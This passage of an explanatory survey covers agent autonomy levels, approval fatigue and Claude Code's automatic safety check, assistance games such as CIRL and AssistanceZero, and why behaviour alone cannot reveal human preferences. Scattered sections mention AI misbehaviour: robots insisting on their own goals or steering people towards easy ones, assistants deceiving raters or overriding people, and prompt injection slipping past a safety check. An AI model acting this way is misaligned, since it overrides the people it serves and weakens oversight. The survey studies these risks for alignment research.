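Language also lets the person answer more precisely than a joystick does, but the person loses the continuous view of the work. Someone steering a robot arm sees it drift and can correct it within a second, whereas an agent may take dozens of actions between messages.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user:

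| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

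*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these levels, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea work. The vocabulary is not yet settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents two schemes that use "consultant" in nearly opposite ways. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent leads, whereas in the other, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it.

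Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent can ask before every step. They propose measuring autonomy by testing an agent alone, then adding human help until it succeeds, to find the least human involvement needed for the task.

In practice, users change the level of autonomy themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and intervening when needed, though the data cannot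 show whether individuals changed or cautious users left.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions presumably supplied information that the agent should have asked for. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

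*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reports that the signal that best detects a failing agent run is not the best one for choosing when to intervene, and that simple uncertainty thresholds also flag successful runs. Its method learns to estimate how much an intervention would achieve at each step, and separately limits how often it disturbs runs that would have succeeded anyway.

### When approval becomes a habit

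A request for approval protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests that people engage more with a real choice than with a routine command.

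The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

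These figures change the value of asking. If a person catches a bad action with probability $h$, a question prevents only that share of the expected loss, so with costs of 10 and 1 asking pays when

$$10\,p\,h > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{10h}$$

At $h = 0.136$, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 74%, and at $h = 0.05$ it is never worthwhile. With higher stakes, the threshold falls: if the loss from an error is 1,000, asking at $h = 0.136$ is worthwhile above a 0.7% chance of error. But every needless prompt may lower $h$ for the prompts that matter, and this simple calculation leaves that effect out.

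In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on several plans. The check lets most actions through and blocks those it classifies as risky. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This is traded control in which a third party, the checking program, determines when the person needs to be involved.

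The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and the evidence comes from the company that sells the product. Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the check is better than constant prompts but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

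### Working together or alone

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested a fuller form of collaboration than approval, in which a person and an agent share a workspace and either can act or send a message at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent running on GPT-4o to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write the related-work section of a paper. They then compared the result with a fully autonomous agent's output from the same initial request.

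Participants preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. With 50 sessions per task, the true rate for related work could plausibly be as low as 53%. The comparison also favours the teams, because the autonomous agent never received the preferences that people revealed along the way, and people may like a result better if they worked on it. The models date from 2024. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes for a person to fix, but it would still need to learn that person's preferences, such as where they want to travel.

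Collaborative teams often completed fewer tasks than autonomous agents when a language model played the user and each session was limited to 30 steps. In travel planning with GPT-4o, the autonomous agent delivered a plan 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the best collaborative version. The collaborative plans scored higher, 0.67 against 0.59, but these scores exclude unfinished sessions. With real people, every session produced a result because they pushed the work to completion.

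Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people, such as agents that worked without reporting progress. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered. People also changed the shared workspace directly. These changes made up between 21% and 32% of their actions, and the share was highest for related work, where users often had firm views about how to organise the papers.

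The researchers also tested whether strict turn-taking was part of the problem. They kept the same agent but made it take turns with the person, with 20 professional users for each of two tasks. In both tasks, 70% preferred the version without forced turns. For travel planning, satisfaction was 3.95 out of 5 without forced turns and 3.55 with them. Participants liked being able to step in while the agent kept working. One still wanted the agent to ask for help when it hit an error, ideally without stopping its other work.

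## Assistance as a game between two players

People who use an assistant learn how it reacts and adjust to it. With a robot arm, they may exaggerate a movement to make their goal obvious, wait while the arm does its part, or settle for the cup it keeps heading towards. Hindsight optimisation and most methods of goal inference leave this out, because they assume the person acts as if no help were coming. An assistance game treats the person as a second player who knows about the assistant and can choose actions partly for their effect on it.

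### Hidden goals and greedy help

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the assistant is the only player. As in hindsight optimisation, the person's goal $g$ is a hidden state. The person follows a fixed policy $\pi(u \mid x, g)$, which may be a poor one. Because this policy is given in advance, the person is mathematically part of the environment that the assistant has to predict.

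Finding the best policy for the assistant is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. But the proof uses unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas a joystick user usually reveals the goal much sooner.

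Fern and colleagues therefore studied a simpler kind of help, such as offering a computer user shortcuts to folders. A useful offer saves the person a step, and a useless one costs nothing. Their greedy assistant keeps a list of the goals that still fit the person's behaviour and offers whatever help suits the largest share of their probability. Suppose the person turns down an offer. If it suited at least half of the probability, that half is gone. If it suited less than half, whatever the person did instead suits no larger a share, so again at most half remains. After $n$ wrong offers, the remaining goals started with a total probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and the true goal is one of them:

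$$p(g) \le 2^{-n}, \quad\text{so}\quad n \le -\log_2 p(g)$$

The expected number of wrong offers is therefore at most the entropy of the goals, $-\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$. This bound is 3 for eight equally likely folders and 10 for 1,024, however long the session lasts. For some tasks, every assistant averages at least half as many mistakes as the bound for equally likely goals.

The result assumes that the person recognises and accepts useful help, and that wrong help does no harm. A person can easily ignore a wrong shortcut, but not a robot arm that pulls towards the wrong cup, so the bound does not apply to a shared joystick.

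### Two players with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, consists of

$$M = \langle X, U, A, T, \Theta, R, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $X$, the person's actions $U$, the assistant's actions $A$ and the transition rule $T$ are those of an ordinary decision process. The set $\Theta$ contains the reward parameters $\theta$ that the person might have. A parameter can stand for a goal or for something like how much a passenger prefers a smooth ride to a fast one. The reward is $R(x,u,a;\theta)$, $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and parameter, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as in Q-learning.

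The person knows $\theta$ and the assistant knows only $P_0$. At every step both act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t, a_t; \theta)\Big]$$

over the person's policy $\pi_H$ as well as the assistant's policy $\pi_R$. Nothing in the definition tells the person to teach or the assistant to learn, but both can pay because they raise the shared reward.

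The shared reward also fixes a flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot could learn from someone's morning behaviour that coffee is rewarding and then get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is to maximize the person's reward, so it gets coffee for the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can find the best pair of policies by solving a partially observable decision process with $|X| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The assistant needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

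### A slightly worse action that says more

One example is a game about office supplies. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes such solo behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each:

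| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own move but gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each is better than making two staples whenever $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, or $\theta > 41/92 \approx 0.446$. By symmetry, making one of each remains the best move until $\theta$ reaches $51/92 \approx 0.554$.

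The robot concludes from this move that $\theta$ is certainly 0.5, although it could be anywhere in the range. It assumes the person acts as if working alone, and such a person would have a reason to make one of each only at $\theta = 0.5$. The mistake does no harm here because 50 of each is the right choice for the whole range, but a sensible person has a reason to violate the robot's assumption.

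Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who showed a robot around a grid where some squares were worth more than others. The simulated person either went straight for the best square or chose a route meant to teach. Over 500 random reward functions, the teaching routes led to significantly better inferences and less lost reward. In their example, the direct route revealed little more than where the best square was, while the teaching route also passed through the second-best area. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach well.

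### A robot that nobody can correct

Misreading can do much more harm. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small tower. One possible target needs two more blocks at the side ("side-side"), and the other needs one at the side and one on top ("side-top"). The person and the robot each have one block left to place, and the person goes first.

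Suppose the robot gives side-side a probability of 0.2, and that is what the person wants. The person puts a block at the side. Under side-side, that was the only good move, whereas under side-top either order would do, so someone working alone would start at the side half the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Side-top is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would have been worse, since it rules out side-side. The person has no move that leads to the right result. This is true whenever the robot's initial probability for side-side is below one third, and assuming a more rational person doesn't change it.

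The robot does better if it assumes the person has anticipated its response. Someone who wanted side-top would start on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. The robot can therefore infer that a person who starts at the side wants side-side. Signalling this way takes no extra effort, and the person can now get either shape whatever the robot first believed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has its own signalling action and signalling takes no extra effort. Many tasks don't meet that condition, and their test was a calculation for this example, without human participants.

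The second robot may misread a person who isn't signalling. If everyone acts as if alone, the first robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, because it is always right about side-top. The second gets side-side right but fails on half of the side-top cases, so its success rate is only 60%. If everyone signals, the second robot is always right and the first still succeeds 80% of the time. With these numbers, assuming that people are signalling improves the success rate only if more than half of them are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the second robot at least responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control even when the robot's model of them is wrong. This control is useful only if people find out which signals work.

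### Why not learn the reward first?

In the usual alternative, the system first learns a reward function from demonstrations or ratings, and then maximises it. An assistant in a game can keep learning while it acts, and can consider what it may learn later when choosing what to do. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than a two-stage system.

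One advantage is that the assistant can ask a question only when the answer could change what it does. After the person makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot still doesn't know $\theta$ exactly if it allows for the person teaching it through those choices. But making 50 of each is best for every value of $\theta$ still possible, so asking would not help. A robot that asked whenever the answer would reduce its uncertainty would ask anyway.

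*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a language-model assistant that proposes several things the user might mean and simulates the answers to a question to estimate whether asking is worthwhile. It also allows for corrections, which can make a question unnecessary. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right with a probability of 0.6, success earns 10 points and asking a question loses 1. If the assistant gets one attempt, guessing is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points and asking is worth $10 - 1 = 9$. If the user can correct a wrong guess for a loss of 2 points, guessing first is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 8 = 9.2$, so the assistant should guess before asking.

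On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. However, another language model simulated the users. Ordinary reasoning models, disappointingly, asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

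The other advantage is that the assistant has a reason to keep options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game in which the person reveals the full reward function only after a delay. Until then, the best assistant balances immediate reward against its ability to serve many possible reward functions later. Suppose a robot is putting up a shelf while its owner is out, and the owner could want either of two heights. Drilling now at the likelier height is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, or 6 on average. Laying out the tools and waiting is worth 9 for either height, so the robot does better to wait, whereas a system that had already settled on one reward function would drill.

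### Conventions and computing costs

These advantages depend on both players following the best pair of policies, but a designer can program only the AI system. There may also be several equally good pairs. For example, a tap on the left could mean "the red cup" or "the blue cup", and either convention works as long as both players use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work.

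*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games that repeat many times. The person's preference can change between rounds, and the person and the assistant start without a common language. The person's algorithm rarely changes its signals, which gives the assistant time to learn what each one means. Together they earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks with time. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

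Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the two sides share a codebook from the start. The proof assumes that the person follows a particular learning algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after each round. The result is useful for understanding what two cooperating programs can do, but real users won't follow the algorithm.

Finding the best pair takes a lot of computation even without the coordination problem. The original method has to consider every rule that assigns an action of the person to each possible $\theta$. With four actions and five goals, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ such rules at each step, and with 20 goals there are about a trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor by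 using the fact that the person already knows $\theta$. Its method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable, and in the solutions the simulated people taught the robot, but published games still had fewer than 20 possible goals until 2025.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to about $10^{400}$ goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. The players move around and place or break blocks, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The two never exchange messages. If $d(x,\theta)$ is the number of placements and removals that would turn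 the current state into the planned house, both players receive

$$R = d(x,\theta) - d(x',\theta)$$

so a correct change earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Some help needs little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined. Decorating the finished house needs a lot.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It could build a house when given the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the person's actions, so the clearest pattern for it to learn was that building lowered the reward.

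AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests good moves and estimates how well the game is going. AssistanceZero's network also uses the history of the game to predict the person's next action and the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house.

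The search uses all four outputs. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the person, works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses:

$$\hat R(h,u,a) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(x,u,a;\theta)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the two actions. If stone belongs at an empty position with probability 0.7, placing it is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The search continues from the new state until it reaches one it has not examined, takes the network's estimate of that state's value, and updates the values of the actions that led there. After many passes, the actions it tried most often are the best candidates. Training then adjusts the network to suggest those actions directly and to predict the rewards, houses and human actions that occurred.

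These are the results over 1,000 unseen houses with a simulated person who imitated human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had already learned what it needed from the search. Without memory, the assistant contributed nothing, as one would expect if the person's past actions are the only clues to the plan.

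### Which simulated person to train with

The assistant needs a simulated partner for training, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates. Two chose actions to maximise reward, one of them approximately following the noisily rational model. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast, finishing 79% and 82% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise, piKL, used search to improve an imitation model. It completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that people completed.

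The choice of human model also affected the assistants' performance. Those trained with reward-maximising partners did worst when tested with the other simulated people, and those trained with piKL partners did best. This is fairly direct evidence that an assistance game is limited by the quality of its model of the person, and that assuming near-rational behaviour can produce a poor one.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two baselines modeled on how companies train AI assistants. One worked like code autocompletion, predicting the person's next action and doing it when confident. The other was trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant. With a piKL partner, these baselines saved the person about 5 of 245 building actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. The second baseline had very little expert data, since the expert had helped in only nine recorded games.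 The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings train the model, because single moves in this game are hard to rate.

Sixteen people then built a house in four conditions, in varying order and after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the assistant trained on expert recordings at 1.7, and a human expert who, like the assistants, couldn't see the plan at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The sample is small, but the result shows that an assistant trained entirely with simulated partners can help real people.

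### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language-model assistants in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden $\theta$. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the score covers the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less from deceiving the user than it would in RLHF, where an answer that fools the rater gets a high score, because the judge would still mark the task as unfinished.

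They did not test this, but others have since built similar systems. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) has a user model and an assistant model practise together on ambiguous questions. The assistant can ask what the user means or give an answer that covers several meanings. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to anticipate the user's reply and penalises extra turns and long messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains an assistant in conversations of at most five turns with a simulated user, whose hidden goals come from summaries of real conversations.

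All of these depend on how well a language model imitates a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that poor simulators are too cooperative, which makes assistants look better than they are. A simulated user who always answers patiently and clearly would presumably also train an assistant to rely on such answers.

### When the person adapts to the robot

In an assistance game the person may change their behaviour, but $\theta$ stays the same. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, lets the goal change too. When the person prefers a worse way to do the task, the robot estimates how willing they are to switch. It insists on the better way if they seem adaptable, and otherwise follows their preference.

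Suppose the robot's way is worth 10, the person's way 6 and a stand-off 2. If the person gives in with probability $p$, insisting is worthwhile when

$$10p + 2(1-p) > 6, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.5$$

The robot can also insist briefly to see what happens, and update its estimate of $p$.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports an experiment with 51 participants. Mutual adaptation led to significantly better performance than always following the person's preference, because many people switched to the robot's goal. Trust was about the same under both approaches. A robot that always insisted on its own goal performed best, but only because the study defined that goal as the best one, and people trusted this robot less.

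If the robot insists on a route that really is faster, and the person only wants to arrive, insisting is helpful. But the person may prefer the other route for a reason that the robot's reward function omits, in which case the robot has talked them out of what they wanted. High trust ratings would not distinguish between these two cases.

An assistant could also steer people towards goals that it finds easy. Suppose it can grasp the right-hand cup 95% of the time and the left-hand cup 70% of the time. If it is scored on reaching whichever cup the person is steering for at the end, it can raise its score by nudging people towards the right-hand cup. A strict assistance game doesn't reward this, because the reward depends on what the person wanted at the start. But the same rule would make the assistant resist someone who had changed their mind on their own. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues'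 guarantees also require that the interaction not affect the sequence of preferences, and they prove fundamental limits to learning good assistance when it does.

Changing the reward to make training easier can reintroduce an incentive for the assistant to work against the person. To get an assistant trained with PPO to build anything, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

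## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

An assistance game depends on an accurate model of the person, but we cannot separate that model from the person's reward by observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't fix the problem.

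### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, habits, false beliefs and biases. A pair fits a person with policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

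The observer in this set-up knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every state. The only thing it doesn't know is how that behaviour divides into a planner and a reward.

Suppose a person always reaches for the same cup, even when it is empty and a full glass stands next to it. A sensible guess is that the person wants a drink and reaches for the cup out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" pairs fit just as well:

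| Planner | Reward | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual: reaches for the cup even when the glass would be better | 1 for getting a drink | Hand over the full glass |
| Indifferent: reaches for the cup whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for reaching for the cup, 0 for anything else | Hand over the cup, even if it is empty |
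| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for reaching for the cup, 0 for anything else | Keep the cup away |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but they require different help. The degenerate pairs can also explain any other behaviour if "reaching for the cup" is replaced with "whatever the person does in this state".

Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, a planner $p$ that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

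### Why more observation does not help

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the person is rational. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which action is best.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a less obvious ambiguity. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

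$$R_h(x,u) = R(x,u) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x,u)\,h(x') - h(x)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $R$. It works like a bonus for entering a state that the person has to pay back on leaving, so it favours no route over another. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour can identify the reward only up to a term of this kind, even if the observer knows how the person plans.

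An extreme case sets the reward to $\log \pi(u \mid x)$, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. If someone picks the cup 80% of the time and the bowl 20%, the cup gets a reward of −0.22 and the bowl −1.61. Rawat and Rust note that this reward always fits a noisily rational person perfectly. Like the greedy pair, it rewards whatever the person does.

Watching the person in a different environment can show that such a reward is wrong. When actions have different consequences, the bonuses no longer cancel, and rewards that predicted the same behaviour in the first environment predict different behaviour in the second. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant.

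But this only works if the observer knows the planner. If the planner is unknown, some planner can be found to fit any new observation. For example, an indifferent planner, which produces the observed actions whatever the person wants, can fit behaviour in a thousand kitchens as well as in one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) likewise concludes that infinite data would not be enough if the planner could be anything.

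Paul Christiano had posed much the same problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano called this the "easy" problem because it removes every difficulty with data and computation, but he still considered it wide open.

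Christiano's main point is that a better model of a person's behaviour does not tell an assistant how to do better than the person. An assistant that copied a perfectly accurate model would reach for the empty cup too. To improve on the person, the assistant needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines what to copy and what to correct. Ordinary machine learning can't produce one, because it scores models by how well they predict behaviour, including the mistakes.

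### How badly an assistant could do

The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy $\pi_A$ that an assistant might follow,

$$\max_R \operatorname{Reg}(\pi_A, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \operatorname{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

So whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

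Suppose a robot can hand someone a cup, take it away or do nothing. These actions are worth 1, −1 and 0 if the person wants the cup, and −1, 1 and 0 if the person wants to be rid of it. Handing it over has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, while doing nothing has a regret of 1 in both. No policy can guarantee a regret below 1, because its regrets in the two cases always add up to 2.

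This is a worst-case bound, and a real assistant may do better. But behaviour alone can't rule out a result this bad, and the safest policy in the example is to give no help.

Behaviour is also ambiguous when an assistant can influence it. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they wanted, and the purchase fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an assistant can gain by overriding a person's choices. It might push people towards behaviour that suits an easily satisfied reward function, even one to which it assigns a low probability. And if it is confident about the reward but the person pursues it badly, it does better by taking control.

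### Why simple explanations do not help

When a person reaches for a cup, "they want a drink and act out of habit" sounds like a simpler explanation than "they hate reaching for the cup and always do the worst thing". Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

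Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that together fit this behaviour become a program for it once a short instruction is added to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, every fitting pair is at least 999,900 bits long. A programmer can also turn the shortest program into the indifferent pair by adding an instruction to ignore the reward and setting the reward to zero. If that addition also takes 100 bits, the indifferent pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need similarly small additions.

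Let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then does what $p$ would do. The pair $(-p, -R)$ also produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, because the two reversals cancel, and its description differs in length by only a few bits. A robot that settled on the reversed pair would predict the person's behaviour perfectly but work against everything they want.

These lengths depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol "0" could stand for the right pair, and every other pair could be extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps like applying a planner or flipping a sign take little code. What counts as reasonable is itself an open question. Their claims have different standings:

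| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every behaviour | Theorem |
| Every policy risks at least half of the maximum regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| Reversing both signs barely changes the complexity | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| The pair that people would find sensible is clearly more complex | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

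The conjecture has the weakest support. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person must describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive wants from behaviour.

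But a planner and reward pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might use both, and the sensible pair would then be slightly simpler than the degenerate ones. Physicists face a similar choice when they divide events into laws and starting conditions, and preferring the simpler division seems to work well for them.

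The sign problem remains even if the conjecture is false. The sensible pair and its reverse differ in length by at most a few bits, and which one is shorter may depend on the language.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair close to the minimum. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's allows the indifferent pair. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which the person is indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the rest.

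### People agree about one another's mistakes

People seem to infer wants from behaviour every day, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. If you see a friend reach for an empty cup, for example, you will probably conclude that they made a mistake, and other people will agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This answer is good, and it is encouraging because suitable assumptions exist and people use them with little effort.

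People can't easily write these assumptions down, and they don't agree on all of them. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

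Economists also need such assumptions. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example of choices between two goods. If everyone is rational, the data imply that half the population would give up a lot of one good for the other, and half only a little. If some people may be irrational, the same data fit a population in which everyone has the same moderate preference and half choose irrationally. A policy that is good for one population could be bad for the other.

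Language models have presumably learned many normative assumptions from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people wanted and where they went wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, because a designer who relies on such a model has decided to trust those judgements. Relying on one may be the most practical way to get the assumptions into a machine, but the model would also learn the disagreements in that writing.

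### Speech, brains and evolution

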